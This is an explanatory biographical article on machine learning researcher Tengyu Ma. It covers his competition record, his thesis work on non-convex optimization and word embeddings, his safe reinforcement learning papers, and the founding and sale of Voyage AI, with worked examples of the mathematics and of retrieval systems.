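# Tengyu Ma: his career from Princeton theory PhD to Stanford professor and founder of Voyage AI

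## Olympiad, Tsinghua and the Princeton thesis, 2007 to 2017

Tengyu Ma, a machine learning researcher, is chief AI scientist at the database company MongoDB and an assistant professor of computer science and statistics at Stanford University. He co-founded Voyage AI, whose models help other AI systems find relevant documents, and was its chief executive before MongoDB bought it in February 2025, according to his speaker biography at AI Engineer, a conference for developers.

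### Competitions and first papers

In 2007 Ma competed for China at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Hanoi, a yearly contest for school students. He scored 28 points out of 42 and won a silver medal, one point short of gold. He tied for 40th place with 14 others in a field of 520. The Olympiad's results list his marks on the six problems as 5, 7, 3, 6, 7 and 0. Only 18 contestants scored three or more on problem 3, and 437 scored zero.

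He went on to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he studied in Andrew Yao's computer science pilot class, according to a biography on the course directory Coursalytics. The Yao class, as most people call it, is a selective undergraduate program that Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, set up after leaving Princeton for Tsinghua. Tsinghua reported that Yao told new students the aim was to bring them level with their counterparts at places like MIT and Stanford. The university's *Welcome to Yao Class* describes semester-long exchanges with MIT and the University of Michigan, each open to four students a year.

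In December 2010, Ma placed among the nine students ranked just below the five Fellows in the Putnam, the main university mathematics contest in North America. The Putnam Competition's *Announcement of winners of the seventy-first competition held on December 4, 2010* lists him under Rice University, in Houston. Only undergraduates enrolled at a US or Canadian college may enter, as The Mass Media's *UMass Boston team scores high on prestigious math competition* explains, so Ma must have been enrolled at Rice that fall, most likely as a visiting student on the kind of exchange described above. By January 2011 he was giving Tsinghua as his affiliation on a paper.

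The organizers listed the nine alphabetically, so Ma could have placed anywhere from sixth to fourteenth. A later Simons Foundation biography, *Tengyu Ma, B.S*, places him eighth and confirms that the Putnam contestant and the Princeton student are the same person. The competition had 4,296 contestants. When Worcester Polytechnic Institute (2011) announced that its own student was among the nine, its president said the median Putnam score is zero out of 120. John Pardon, another of the nine, and Yu Deng, a Putnam Fellow in the same competition, both won Fields Medals in 2026, according to Princeton University's *Princeton alumni awarded three of four 2026 Fields Medals in math* (2026).

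The January 2011 paper is about a party puzzle. Each of n players gets a red or blue hat at random and sees every hat but their own. The players then simultaneously guess their own color or pass. In the original version, the group wins if at least one player guesses right and nobody guesses wrong. In one strategy for three players, anyone who sees two hats of the same color guesses the other color, and everyone else passes. This fails only when all three hats match, which happens in two of the eight possible arrangements, so the group wins three quarters of the time.

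*A New Variation of Hat Guessing Games* (Ma, Sun and Yu, 2011) raised the number of correct guesses needed to win from one to k. With n players, no strategy can then win more often than n/(n + k). If a player guesses right and that player's hat changes color, the player still sees the same hats and makes the same guess, which is now wrong. Each correct guess in a winning arrangement therefore corresponds to a wrong guess in a losing one. A winning arrangement has at least k correct guesses and a losing one has at most n wrong guesses, so the share of winning arrangements is at most n/(n + k). The main theorem is that players can reach this limit whenever n = 2^s − k, provided s is at least twice log₂ k (rounded up). For k = 1, strategies that reach the limit correspond to perfect error-correcting codes, which is why the puzzle interests computer scientists. A companion paper, *On a Conjecture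 of Butler and Graham* (2011), studied a variant in which exactly a or exactly b players must guess right.

Ma's other early paper came out of a visit to Microsoft Research Asia. In the classical secretary problem, candidates arrive in random order and the interviewer must hire or reject each on the spot; the best known strategy gets the top candidate with probability 1/e, about 37%. In *The Simulated Greedy Algorithm for Several Submodular Matroid Secretary Problems*, Ma, Tang and Wang (2011) studied versions with many hires and rules about which sets of hires are allowed. One such rule is a nested quota, such as ten hires for the company and at most three for any department.

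Their algorithm passes over a random share of the candidates and works out which of them a greedy recruiter would have picked. It then hires a later candidate only if adding that person would have changed the greedy picks and the quotas still allow it. When the quotas are nested and a group's value is the sum of its members' values, the algorithm achieves on average at least 1/9.6 of the best total possible in hindsight. The previous guarantee was 3/16,000.

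### Princeton and the thesis

Ma took his PhD at Princeton under Sanjeev Arora, a theorist who had moved from studying the limits of computation to machine learning. He received a Princeton Honorific Fellowship, a Siebel Scholarship, an IBM PhD Fellowship and the Simons Award for graduate students in theoretical computer science, according to Caltech's notice for his March 2017 talk, *Better understanding of non-convex methods in machine learning* (2017). He defended his thesis, "Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning: Design, Analysis, and Understanding", on October 12, 2017. The committee members were Arora, Rong Ge of Duke, David Steurer of ETH Zurich, Elad Hazan and Mark Braverman, according to Princeton University's notice (2017). By then Ma had started a year at Facebook, if the dates on the business directory The Org are right.

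The thesis relies on a few terms from optimization. Training a model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to minimize a loss function, which measures how badly the model fits its data. Gradient descent lowers the loss by taking repeated small steps in the direction of steepest decrease. If the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, this leads to the bottom. Non-convex optimization is harder because the loss may have several valleys. Gradient descent can then end up in a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it but perhaps not the lowest overall (the global minimum). There can also be saddle points, which are flat at the exact spot but have some direction that still leads down, like a mountain pass.

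In *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, a book chapter that revisits some of the thesis material, Ma (2020) notes that finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in the worst case, even for polynomials of degree four, so nobody expects an efficient general method. Yet people train non-convex models every day and mostly get good results. The losses that come up in practice must be special in some way, and in his thesis Ma tries to work out how.

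One strategy is to use a rough method that takes little compute to find a starting point from which gradient descent can reach the right answer. Ma worked out such methods for sparse coding, where the task is to learn a dictionary of patterns so that each data point is a mix of only a few of them, and for topic models, which treat a document as a blend of topics. He also built a general framework for proving that, given a good start, each step of gradient descent moves the parameters closer to the right answer, and applied it to sparse coding.

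Practitioners usually start from random numbers rather than a carefully chosen point, and that works too. The thesis's remaining strategy addresses this by proving that every local minimum of a given loss is also a global one, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm reaches. Ma and his co-authors did this for matrix completion and for linear dynamical systems, which are like simple recurrent neural networks whose hidden state evolves by a linear rule.

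### Matrix completion

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as one of film ratings with a row for each viewer, a column for each film and most of the cells empty. This is impossible unless the table has some structure. The usual assumption is that it has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors, such as a taste for comedy, account for all the entries.

Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, took the symmetric form of the problem. The unknown d × d table M equals ZZᵀ, where Z has d rows and only r columns, with r much smaller than d. The standard practical method guesses a matrix X of the same shape as Z and lowers the squared error on the cells that are visible:

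f(X) = ½ Σ (Mᵢⱼ − (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ)², summed over the observed cells (i, j).

Because X multiplies itself, this is non-convex. A convex alternative has the cleanest guarantees, but its fastest versions with proofs need memory proportional to d², compared with d times r for the method above. Most earlier proofs for the non-convex method assumed a starting point already close to the answer.

It helps to look first at a case small enough to work by hand, with nothing missing. Let M be the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and look for a single vector x = (a, b) that makes f(x) = ‖xxᵀ − M‖² small. Written out,

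f(a, b) = (a² − 2)² + 2a²b² + (b² − 1)².

The slope of f is zero at exactly five points. At the origin, f is 4 + 1 = 5 and decreases in every direction. At (0, 1) and (0, −1), f is 4. At (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), f is 1, its lowest possible value, because a single vector can capture the larger diagonal entry but not both entries.

The point (0, 1) is a saddle point, not a local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. Moving along the b axis from there raises f, but moving to (t, 1) changes the value to (t² − 2)² + 2t² = 4 − 2t² + t⁴, which is below the value of 4 at (0, 1) for any small nonzero t. At t = 0.5, it is about 3.56. By symmetry, (0, −1) is also a saddle point. The only local minima are the two global ones.

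In the book chapter, Ma proves the general version (with a factor of ½ in front, which halves all these values). The flat points are eigenvectors of M, the directions that M only stretches, scaled so that their squared length equals the stretch. From any flat point except those with the largest stretch, a small move along the top eigenvector lowers the loss. The drop is second-order, the −2t² above, which matters because algorithms can efficiently escape saddles that curve downward like this, called strict saddles. They may stall on flatter ones, and Ma warns that leaving out the strictness condition leads to "misleadingly strong statements".

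When cells are missing, the theorem assumes that each cell is visible independently with some probability p. It also assumes that no row of Z is much larger than the others, with each row's length at most μ/√d times the overall size of Z, for some modest μ. Otherwise M might be zero except in one small corner, and a random sample of cells would contain almost nothing but zeros. The ratio κ between the largest and smallest singular values of Z, roughly the strength of its strongest hidden factor over its weakest, must also stay bounded. To keep X as spread out as Z, Ge and colleagues added a penalty to f that grows with the fourth power of the amount by which the length of a row of X exceeds a threshold.

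Under these conditions, suppose that

p ≥ C · max(μ⁶κ¹⁶r⁴, μ⁴κ⁴r⁶) · (log² d)/d

for a large enough constant C. Then, with high probability over which cells are visible, every local minimum X satisfies XXᵀ = M exactly. Combined with earlier results on how algorithms leave saddle points, this means that stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses a random sample of the data at each step, recovers M from any starting point in polynomial time. The result survives noise about as large as the entries themselves, with approximate recovery in place of exact, if p is large enough.

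The eigenvector argument fails when cells are missing, because nobody can then solve for the flat points. The three authors therefore looked for a different proof of the fully observed case that would still work when only some cells are sampled. When r = 1, M = zzᵀ for a vector z of length 1. If the slope at x is zero, multiplying it by x gives ⟨x, z⟩² = ‖x‖⁴, where ⟨x, z⟩ is the inner product. If the loss does not curve downward in the direction z, then ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, z⟩² ≥ 1, which forces ‖x‖² to be at least 1/3. So x is not zero, and by the first equation neither is ⟨x, z⟩. Multiplying the zero slope by z gives ⟨x, z⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0, so x has length 1, and the first equation then gives x = z or x = −z.

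Every quantity in that argument is a sum over the cells of the table. A random sample of cells gives about p times the full sum, so each step still holds, with a small error. The approximation is reliable only when x has no huge coordinates, and the penalty term handles the cases where it does.

The share of cells required shrinks toward zero as the table grows, which is the right qualitative behavior, but the constants are very large. With r = 2, κ = 2 and μ = 1, the factor in front of (log² d)/d is already over a million, so for any table of ordinary size the theorem requires more cells than there are. It is better read as an explanation of why the landscape is benign than as a guide to how much data one needs. It also does not cover the viewer-by-film table of the opening example, which is not symmetric and is harder to handle. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*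 (2017) extended the approach to such tables a year later.

The paper won the best student paper award at NIPS 2016, the leading machine learning conference (now NeurIPS). Caltech's notice lists the award in Ma's biography, and Stanford University's *Tengyu Ma* lists it too. The Caltech notice also puts the matrix completion theorem first among the results he would present, but doesn't connect it to the award.

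### Word and sentence embeddings

In the last part of the thesis, Ma turned to why a model produced by a non-convex method looks the way it does, using word embeddings as his case. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word, arranged so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Two popular programs of the time, word2vec and GloVe, trained embeddings with different non-convex losses and got similar results. Curiously, in both, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

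The explanation, which Ma worked out with Arora and others in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016), starts from an imaginary process that writes text. A "discourse vector" c, standing for what the text is currently about, drifts slowly at random. At each moment the process emits a word w with probability proportional to exp(⟨v_w, c⟩), where v_w is that word's vector, so words that point the same way as the topic come up more often. If word vectors are spread fairly evenly over all directions, one can average over the unknown topic and get

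log [p(w, w′) / (p(w) p(w′))] ≈ ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩ / d,

where d is now the number of dimensions. The left side, called pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would by chance. So the inner products of word vectors simply encode co-occurrence counts, and programs that fit those counts in different ways should end up with similar vectors.

The analogies follow from the same formula. For most words, the ratio between the chance of appearing near "king" and the chance of appearing near "queen" is about the same as the ratio for "man" and "woman". The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" therefore has nearly the same inner product with most word vectors as "man" minus "woman" does, so the two differences must be nearly equal. This explanation depends on real text behaving somewhat like the imaginary process, which has no grammar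 or word order.

*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings* (2017), by Arora, Yingyu Liang and Ma, put the model to practical use by representing a whole sentence as a single vector. They averaged the vectors of the sentence's words, giving each word the weight a/(a + p(w)), where p(w) is the word's overall frequency and a is a small constant. With a = 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of about 0.02, and a word that appears once in 100,000 gets 0.99. Then they found the direction that the sentence vectors had most in common and subtracted it from each, since it mostly reflected syntax and filler. The weights can be derived from the model if it is also allowed to produce common words regardless of topic.

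On tests of whether two sentences mean similar things, the weighting improved scores by roughly 10% to 30% over plain averaging. The method ignored word order and needed no labeled data, yet it beat more elaborate methods, including recurrent neural networks trained on labeled examples.

### The ACM honorable mention

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the thesis one of two honorable mentions for its 2018 Doctoral Dissertation Award. Chelsea Finn of Berkeley won the award, and Ryan Beckett, also of Princeton, received the other honorable mention. In the citation on its page *Tengyu Ma*, ACM praises both the convergence proofs and the work on language embeddings.

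In *Three Ph.D. theses win honors in networking, machine learning* (Hulette, 2019), Arora said the thesis "breaks new ground" and credited Ma with finding clear and natural conditions under which non-convex methods provably work. He added that the problems Ma had studied "can be seen as simple/shallow subcases of deep models". That connection is a reason to care about the problems, but the theorems cover only these simpler cases. In the 2020 book chapter, Ma still called it a hypothesis that most local minima are nearly global for the losses people use in machine learning.

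## Facebook AI Research and the Stanford faculty, 2017 to 2023

Ma spent the year after Princeton at Facebook AI Research. The Org lists him as a visiting scientist there from August 2017 to August 2018. He gave the lab as his affiliation on *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2017), written with Yuanzhi Li of Princeton and Hongyang Zhang of Stanford. The paper won a best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and appears first in the proceedings (PMLR, 2018).

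### Why gradient descent finds the simple answer

In the thesis work on matrix completion, every local minimum gave the right table. But large neural networks have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, and some of those do badly on new data. Gradient descent tends to find one that does well, even though the loss doesn't favor it. Researchers call this implicit regularization, and the COLT paper proves that it happens in one model.

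The problem is matrix sensing, a relative of matrix completion. There is an unknown symmetric d × d table X* of low rank r, with no negative eigenvalues. Instead of seeing some of its cells, one sees m measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X*⟩, each a weighted sum of all the cells with known weights Aᵢ. The model guesses UUᵀ and lowers

f(U) = (1/2m) Σ (yᵢ − ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩)².

In the matrix completion paper, the guess had only r columns, which required knowing the rank in advance. Here U is a full d × d matrix, so it has d² adjustable numbers (10,000 for d = 100), far more than the number of measurements when d is large and r is small. Many choices of U therefore match every measurement even though UUᵀ is far from X*.

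Gradient descent starts from U = αB, where α is a tiny number and B is an orthonormal matrix such as the identity. With unlimited random measurements, each step of size η would be

U ← U + η(X* − UUᵀ)U.

Suppose X* is the 2 × 2 table with 1 and 0 on the diagonal, and U is diagonal with entries u₁ and u₂. Each step multiplies u₁ by 1 + η(1 − u₁²) and u₂ by 1 − ηu₂². If both start at 0.001 and η is 0.1, u₁ grows by about 10% a step at first and reaches about 0.999 after 100 steps, while u₂ barely moves from 0.001 and contributes only a millionth to the table. If both had started at 1, u₂ would still be about 0.2 after 100 steps, and with few measurements the data may not push it lower.

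Limited measurements add errors to every step. To control these errors, the proof assumes the restricted isometry property, meaning that for every matrix X of rank at most 4r, the average of the squared measurements ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² is within a factor of 1 ± δ of the sum of X's squared entries. This cannot hold for all matrices, because with so few measurements, every measurement of some nonzero matrices is zero. But gradient descent from a small start only passes through matrices of nearly low rank, for which the measurements are reliable. The hard part of the proof is showing that U reaches the answer before the leftover errors grow large.

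Scale X* so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and let 1/κ be its smallest nonzero one. If δ is at most c/(κ³√r log² d) for a small constant c, and α and η are small enough, then

‖UUᵀ − X*‖² ≲ α√d/κ²

at any step between roughly κ log(d/α)/η and 1/(η√(dκα)). The error depends on the size of the starting point and not on the number of parameters. With d = 100, κ = 1 and α = 1/d⁵, and ignoring constants, the bound is about a billionth and holds from step 28/η to step 10,000/η, so there is no need to stop at just the right moment. For bounded κ, random Gaussian weights satisfy the assumption once m is about dr², up to logarithmic factors.

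Writing the table as a product also matters, because gradient descent that adjusts the table directly from an equally small start reaches a solution that does poorly on new measurements. In the product form, every update is multiplied by U, so a direction in which U is tiny picks up only a tiny error.

Li and colleagues thereby settled a conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues about which solutions gradient descent converges to, for matrix sensing under this assumption. They also extended the result to a neural network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The network's output for a data point x is ⟨xxᵀ, UUᵀ⟩, so each example acts as a measurement with weights xxᵀ. These measurements don't satisfy the restricted isometry property, so the extension requires a modified algorithm, Gaussian data and on the order of dr⁵κ⁶ examples. Practical networks rarely use squaring. The result is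 best taken as proof that implicit regularization can happen outside linear models, and it doesn't explain why large networks do well.

Ma kept working on the question at Stanford. In slides for a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, Ma argued that a poor understanding of generalization, meaning performance on new data, holds back the study of optimization, because faster training may produce a worse model. One example was Ma's work with Yuanzhi Li and Colin Wei on why starting training with large steps can produce better models. Ma wrote that this phenomenon could be explained "for some toy cases with complicated analysis".

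### Stanford

Ma joined Stanford as an assistant professor in September 2018, according to The Org. His own Stanford page and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI both list the post as being in computer science and statistics. His Stanford University profile lists only a computer science appointment, although some of the courses on it have statistics course numbers.

Between 2020 and 2023 he taught CS229, Stanford's general machine learning course, once each academic year. He also taught CS229M, on machine learning theory, in the first two of those years and an introduction to nonparametric statistics in the first and third.

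In February 2021 he won a Sloan Research Fellowship, one of 128 awarded that year to researchers in the United States and Canada. Stanford News (2021) reported that the fellowship pays $75,000 over two years, which fellows may spend on their research as they wish. His speaker biography for the AI Council conference also lists a CAREER Award, a National Science Foundation grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching.

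### Safe reinforcement learning

Some of the Sloan money supported a paper on safe reinforcement learning, one of two that Ma presented with co-authors at NeurIPS in 2021. This is the part of his research closest to AI safety. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. Some errors can break a robot or injure someone, and ordinary algorithms learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Safe exploration means avoiding harm during the learning itself.

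In both papers, an engineer specifies which states are unsafe, such as a robot lying on the floor. That isn't enough, because some states that are safe in themselves lead inevitably to unsafe ones. For example, a car may not have hit a pedestrian yet but be going too fast to stop in time. The papers' term for such states is "irrecoverable". The engineer doesn't specify these, so the algorithm has to identify them using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Yuping Luo of Princeton, a co-author of both papers, had already worked with Ma on such models. In a 2019 paper, they and others proved a lower bound on how well a policy does in the real environment, given how well it does in the learned model.

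#### Barrier certificates

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aimed for no safety violations at all during training. Their method relies on a tool from control theory. A barrier certificate is a function h that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. h is at least zero at the starting state.
2. h is below zero at every unsafe state.
3. If h is at least zero now, it will be at least zero after the policy's next action.

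Together they guarantee that the system never leaves the region where h ≥ 0, and that region contains no unsafe states.

For a car braking at full force toward a wall, one can write a certificate h by hand. It is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the deceleration. If the car is 50 meters from the wall and moving at 20 meters per second, with b = 5 meters per second squared, the stopping distance is 40 meters and h is 10. Both distances shrink at the same rate as the car brakes, so h stays at 10 and the car stops 10 meters short of the wall. At 25 meters per second, the stopping distance is 62.5 meters and h is −12.5, so the car will hit the wall even though it hasn't reached it yet.

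Writing this down requires knowledge of the brakes, and most systems have no such simple formula. Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS, learns the certificate along with everything else. It starts from a policy that is safe but earns little reward, then repeats four steps.

First, it collects data. It generates 100 candidate actions by adding noise to the current policy and takes one that would keep the system inside the certified region. If none would, it uses the certified policy's action.

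CRABS then trains five neural networks on all the data so far to predict the next state. They start from different random settings, so they disagree where data are scarce. CRABS treats their five predictions as the possible next states, and the third condition must hold for all of them.

Then it trains the certificate, which has the form

h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s),

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). B is a hand-written function that is close to zero in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. At the start, softplus(0) is about 0.69, so h is about 0.31 whatever f is. In unsafe states h is always negative. The first two conditions therefore hold automatically, and training only has to deal with the third. The algorithm searches the certified region for states from which a predicted next state falls outside it, and adjusts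 f to remove them. An extra term in the loss discourages the region from shrinking compared with the previous round.

Finally, it improves the policy's reward while keeping the policy certified, using the same kind of search for bad cases. As data accumulate, the five networks' predictions agree over a wider area, so the certified region can grow and the policy can explore further.

The tests used four simulated tasks with a pole that either hangs on a fixed pivot or stands on a moving cart. Three of them reward the system for going close to the limit:

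| Task | What earns reward | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Keeping the pole vertical | Pole more than about 86° from vertical |
| Tilt | Holding the pole at about 24°, the steepest lean it can sustain | Same as Upright |
| Move | Getting the cart far from the center | Pole beyond about 11°, or cart too far out |
| Swing | Swinging the pole as wide as possible | Pole beyond about 86°, or cart too far out |

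CRABS had no violations on any task in four runs each. Luo and Ma compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose only safety measure was a penalty for violations, and with three safe reinforcement learning methods: CPO, Recovery RL and SQRL. The existing safe methods needed at least 80 unsafe attempts even on the simple pendulum, and several hundred on some tasks. Recovery RL and SQRL also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, and the counts exclude the unsafe attempts in that data. SAC ended with more reward than CRABS on the Move and Swing tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a handwritten one, the algorithm earned little reward and had many violations.

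The count of zero violations excludes the preparation for CRABS, which must begin with a safe policy. Luo and Ma got this policy by running SAC for 100,000 steps, checking it every 10,000 and keeping the first version that was safe. SAC learns by making mistakes, so this preparation very likely involved violations. For Move and Swing, Luo and Ma also trained the first model on 500 safe attempts made by adding noise to that policy. On a real robot, an engineer would have to supply a safe controller some other way.

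The algorithm does not come with a proof of safety either. The guarantee holds if the true next state is always among the predicted ones, and the five neural networks only approximate that condition. The search for bad cases can also miss some. The tasks have two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma left larger systems as an open problem because accurate models of them need much more data. Even Swing took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, and the certificate took more than half of that time.

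#### Penalizing predicted danger

The method in the other paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), allows some violations, but it handles harder tasks and doesn't need a safe policy to start from. It assumes that once the system enters an irrecoverable state, a violation follows within H steps whatever the system does. For example, a car that can no longer avoid a crash will crash within the time it takes to brake to a stop. The system therefore only needs to predict a short way ahead, which helps because errors in a learned model accumulate over long predictions.

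The method treats an unsafe state as a trap that pays −C at every step forever. The question is how large C must be. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ as much as one now, with γ slightly below 1. An action that leads to danger can earn at most r_max for H steps before the penalty begins, for a total of

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ).

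A safe action can always be followed by more safe actions, so it is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 when H is 10 and 151 when H is 500. Dangers that build slowly need much larger penalties because discounting reduces the weight of distant harm.

That argument assumes a perfect model, but Thomas and colleagues also proved a conditional version for a learned one. Again the model must give a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. Each action's value is based on the worst state in the set, and if the best action's value is still at least r_min/(1 − γ), that action is safe. In their experiments, planning for the worst case made the system explore too little. They averaged over the predictions instead, so the guarantee does not strictly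 apply to the algorithm they tested.

They tested it on four simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) that earned reward by moving forward. The cheetah committed a violation if its head touched the ground, and the others if they fell over. The algorithm looked 10 steps ahead. Over five runs per method, it matched or beat the reward of four safe reinforcement learning methods that don't use a model, with far fewer violations. The same algorithm with C set to zero learned about as fast but had more violations. Raising C reduced violations and slowed learning.

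The certificate method is better for a machine that must never fail, provided the machine is simple and a safe way to run it is already known. The penalty method fits cases where a few falls are tolerable. Both require an engineer to say in advance which states are unsafe, which is reasonable for a robot that might fall over but much harder for a system whose harms nobody can list. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the general idea of checking imagined futures for danger to systems in which one policy sets subgoals for another.

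### Google and the research group

From July 2022 to June 2023, Ma was also visiting faculty at Google, according to The Org. The bibliography dblp lists papers he wrote around that time with Google researchers such as Denny Zhou and Quoc Le. Several concern in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Another, *DoReMi*, is about choosing a mix of training data that helps a language model learn faster.

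Ma co-advised Sang Michael Xie, the Stanford doctoral student who was first author on *DoReMi*. Their other papers together include one that explains in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model infers from the examples what kind of text it is processing.

Stanford University's profile of Ma, which dates from the 2023–24 academic year, confirms most of his other doctoral students. dblp shows what they worked on with him:

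- Garrett Thomas worked on reinforcement learning with learned models, including the penalty method above.
- Jeff HaoChen developed theory for contrastive learning, which trains embeddings by pulling related items together and pushing unrelated ones apart.
- Kefan Dong moved from the theory of reinforcement learning to language models that prove mathematical theorems.
- Hong Liu studied how language models train, was first author of the paper on the Sophia optimizer, and later co-founded Voyage AI with Ma.
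- Arvind Mahankali proved results about in-context learning in very simple transformers, the type of network behind language models.
- Neil Band worked on getting language models to express the right degree of confidence in long answers.

Colin Wei wrote 14 conference papers with Ma between 2019 and 2023, more than anyone else. Many of them are about how to predict a network's performance on new data from properties that can be measured in training. According to a notice for one of Ma's talks at the University of Chicago, he, Wei and others also trained networks to improve those properties, and accuracy went up.

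Zhiyuan Li was a postdoc with Ma from September 2022 to August 2023, according to Li's CV, and then became an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Like Ma, Li had gone from the Yao class to a Princeton PhD under Arora. Li, Ma and Kaiyue Wen studied sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for flat valleys in the loss because models found there often do better on new data. In a 2023 NeurIPS paper, they argued that flatness cannot fully explain why the method works.

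## Voyage AI from founding to sale, 2023 to February 2025

Ma founded Voyage AI in Palo Alto in 2023, according to CRN's *MongoDB Looks To Improve AI Application Accuracy With Acquisition*. His co-founder Hong Liu led its research, according to AI Engineer's *MongoDB / Voyage AI*. Stanford's profile of Ma lists him as on partial leave from October 1, 2023 to June 30, 2024. Plushcap, a site that catalogs company blogs, dates Voyage's announcement of its first model to October 29, 2023.

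### Why a company

In a 2024 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Insights from Tengu Ma on AI Retrieval*, Ma said that starting a company was already part of his career plan and that he had chosen Stanford partly for its ties to industry. The timing seemed right to him because applying machine learning had become much easier. His old Stanford teaching slides listed seven steps for a business, including defining the problem, collecting data, choosing a loss function and training the model. Now a business could use a large general-purpose model that someone else had trained, and only had to write a prompt and connect the model to its documents.

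Ma chose the product after talking to potential customers. They could quickly put together a system that fetched documents and used them to answer questions, but the answers were often poor. He concluded that this was usually because the system had fetched the wrong documents.

Voyage had about ten employees at the time of the interview. Goodwin, the law firm that later advised Voyage on the sale, describes a team of academics from Stanford, MIT and UC Berkeley and engineers from companies such as Google, Meta and Uber. Ma found running the company closer to running a university lab than to doing research at a big technology firm, because the head of a lab also handles its finances and human resources.

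One early customer was LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models. By November 2023, its documentation chatbot ran on a Voyage model. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, announced a partnership with Voyage on custom legal models in July 2024. Ma mentioned a chemistry company that searched its own product descriptions. By the time of the sale, Voyage's customers included Replit, a coding platform, and Anthropic, which recommends Voyage's models in its developer documentation.

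Voyage announced a $20 million Series A round on October 3, 2024, bringing its total funding to $28 million. CRV led the round, and Snowflake, Databricks, Wing VC, Conviction, Pear VC, Tectonic Capital, Mayfield Fund and Fusion Fund joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake, Databricks back $20M round for AI data management startup Voyage AI* (2024). Conviction's founder had hosted the podcast interview in which Ma described her as one of his lead investors.

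Snowflake and Databricks, rivals that both store and analyze companies' data, also planned to offer Voyage's models to their customers. Snowflake already had an embedding model, but its engineering chief, Vivek Raghunathan, said in VentureBeat that Voyage's models were "far higher quality for the really hard use cases" (*Why Snowflake is backing embedding startup Voyage AI to improve enterprise RAG*).

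### From question to answer

A language model knows nothing about a company's private documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with this by finding relevant documents first and giving them to the model along with the question. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, or chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and a vector database stores it.
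3. When a user asks something, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too.
4. The database finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.
5. A reranker reads the question together with each of these passages and puts the most relevant first.
6. The language model receives the top passages and writes an answer.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the question's vector is (1, 0) and two passages have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the cosine similarity equals the inner product. The first passage scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 and the second scores 0.6, so the database ranks the first one higher. Real vectors work the same way but have hundreds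 or thousands of numbers.

The embedding model summarizes each passage before anyone asks a question, so the summary may leave out the one detail that matters. The reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can pick up that detail. In the example, it might find that the second passage answers the question and move it to the top. But it has to run once for every passage while the user waits, which is practical for 100 candidates but not for 100 million passages. It also can't retrieve a passage that the database failed to find.

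A short passage gives a vector that captures a specific point, as MongoDB explains in a later post, but it may lose context, such as which contract a clause belongs to. Splitting documents was necessary because early embedding models could process only short texts. Ma expected splitting to matter less as models improved, since newer ones could process a PDF of about 50 pages at once.

Ma objected to the cost of the alternative to retrieval, which was to paste every document into the language model's prompt. The largest prompts of early 2024 held about a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly five books, and many companies have 100 million tokens of documents. Ma compared pasting in everything to reading an entire library to answer a single question. He said that storing the model's intermediate calculations for reuse would lower the cost, but that retrieval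 would still be cheaper.

### Training on pairs

Embedding models learn by contrastive learning, which Jeff HaoChen studied. Training pulls together the vectors of matched pairs, such as an article's title and its text, and pushes apart those of mismatched pairs, such as the same title and another article's text. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because they come from the way people already organize text.

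Voyage kept its recipe private, but a standard loss for one question is

−log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)].

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity with the matched passage, the sum runs over the matched passage and all the mismatched ones, and τ is a small constant that controls how much differences in score matter. With τ = 0.1 and the two passages above, if the matched passage is the one scoring 0.8, the fraction is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is the one scoring 0.6, the fraction is about 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so gradient descent changes the model much more.

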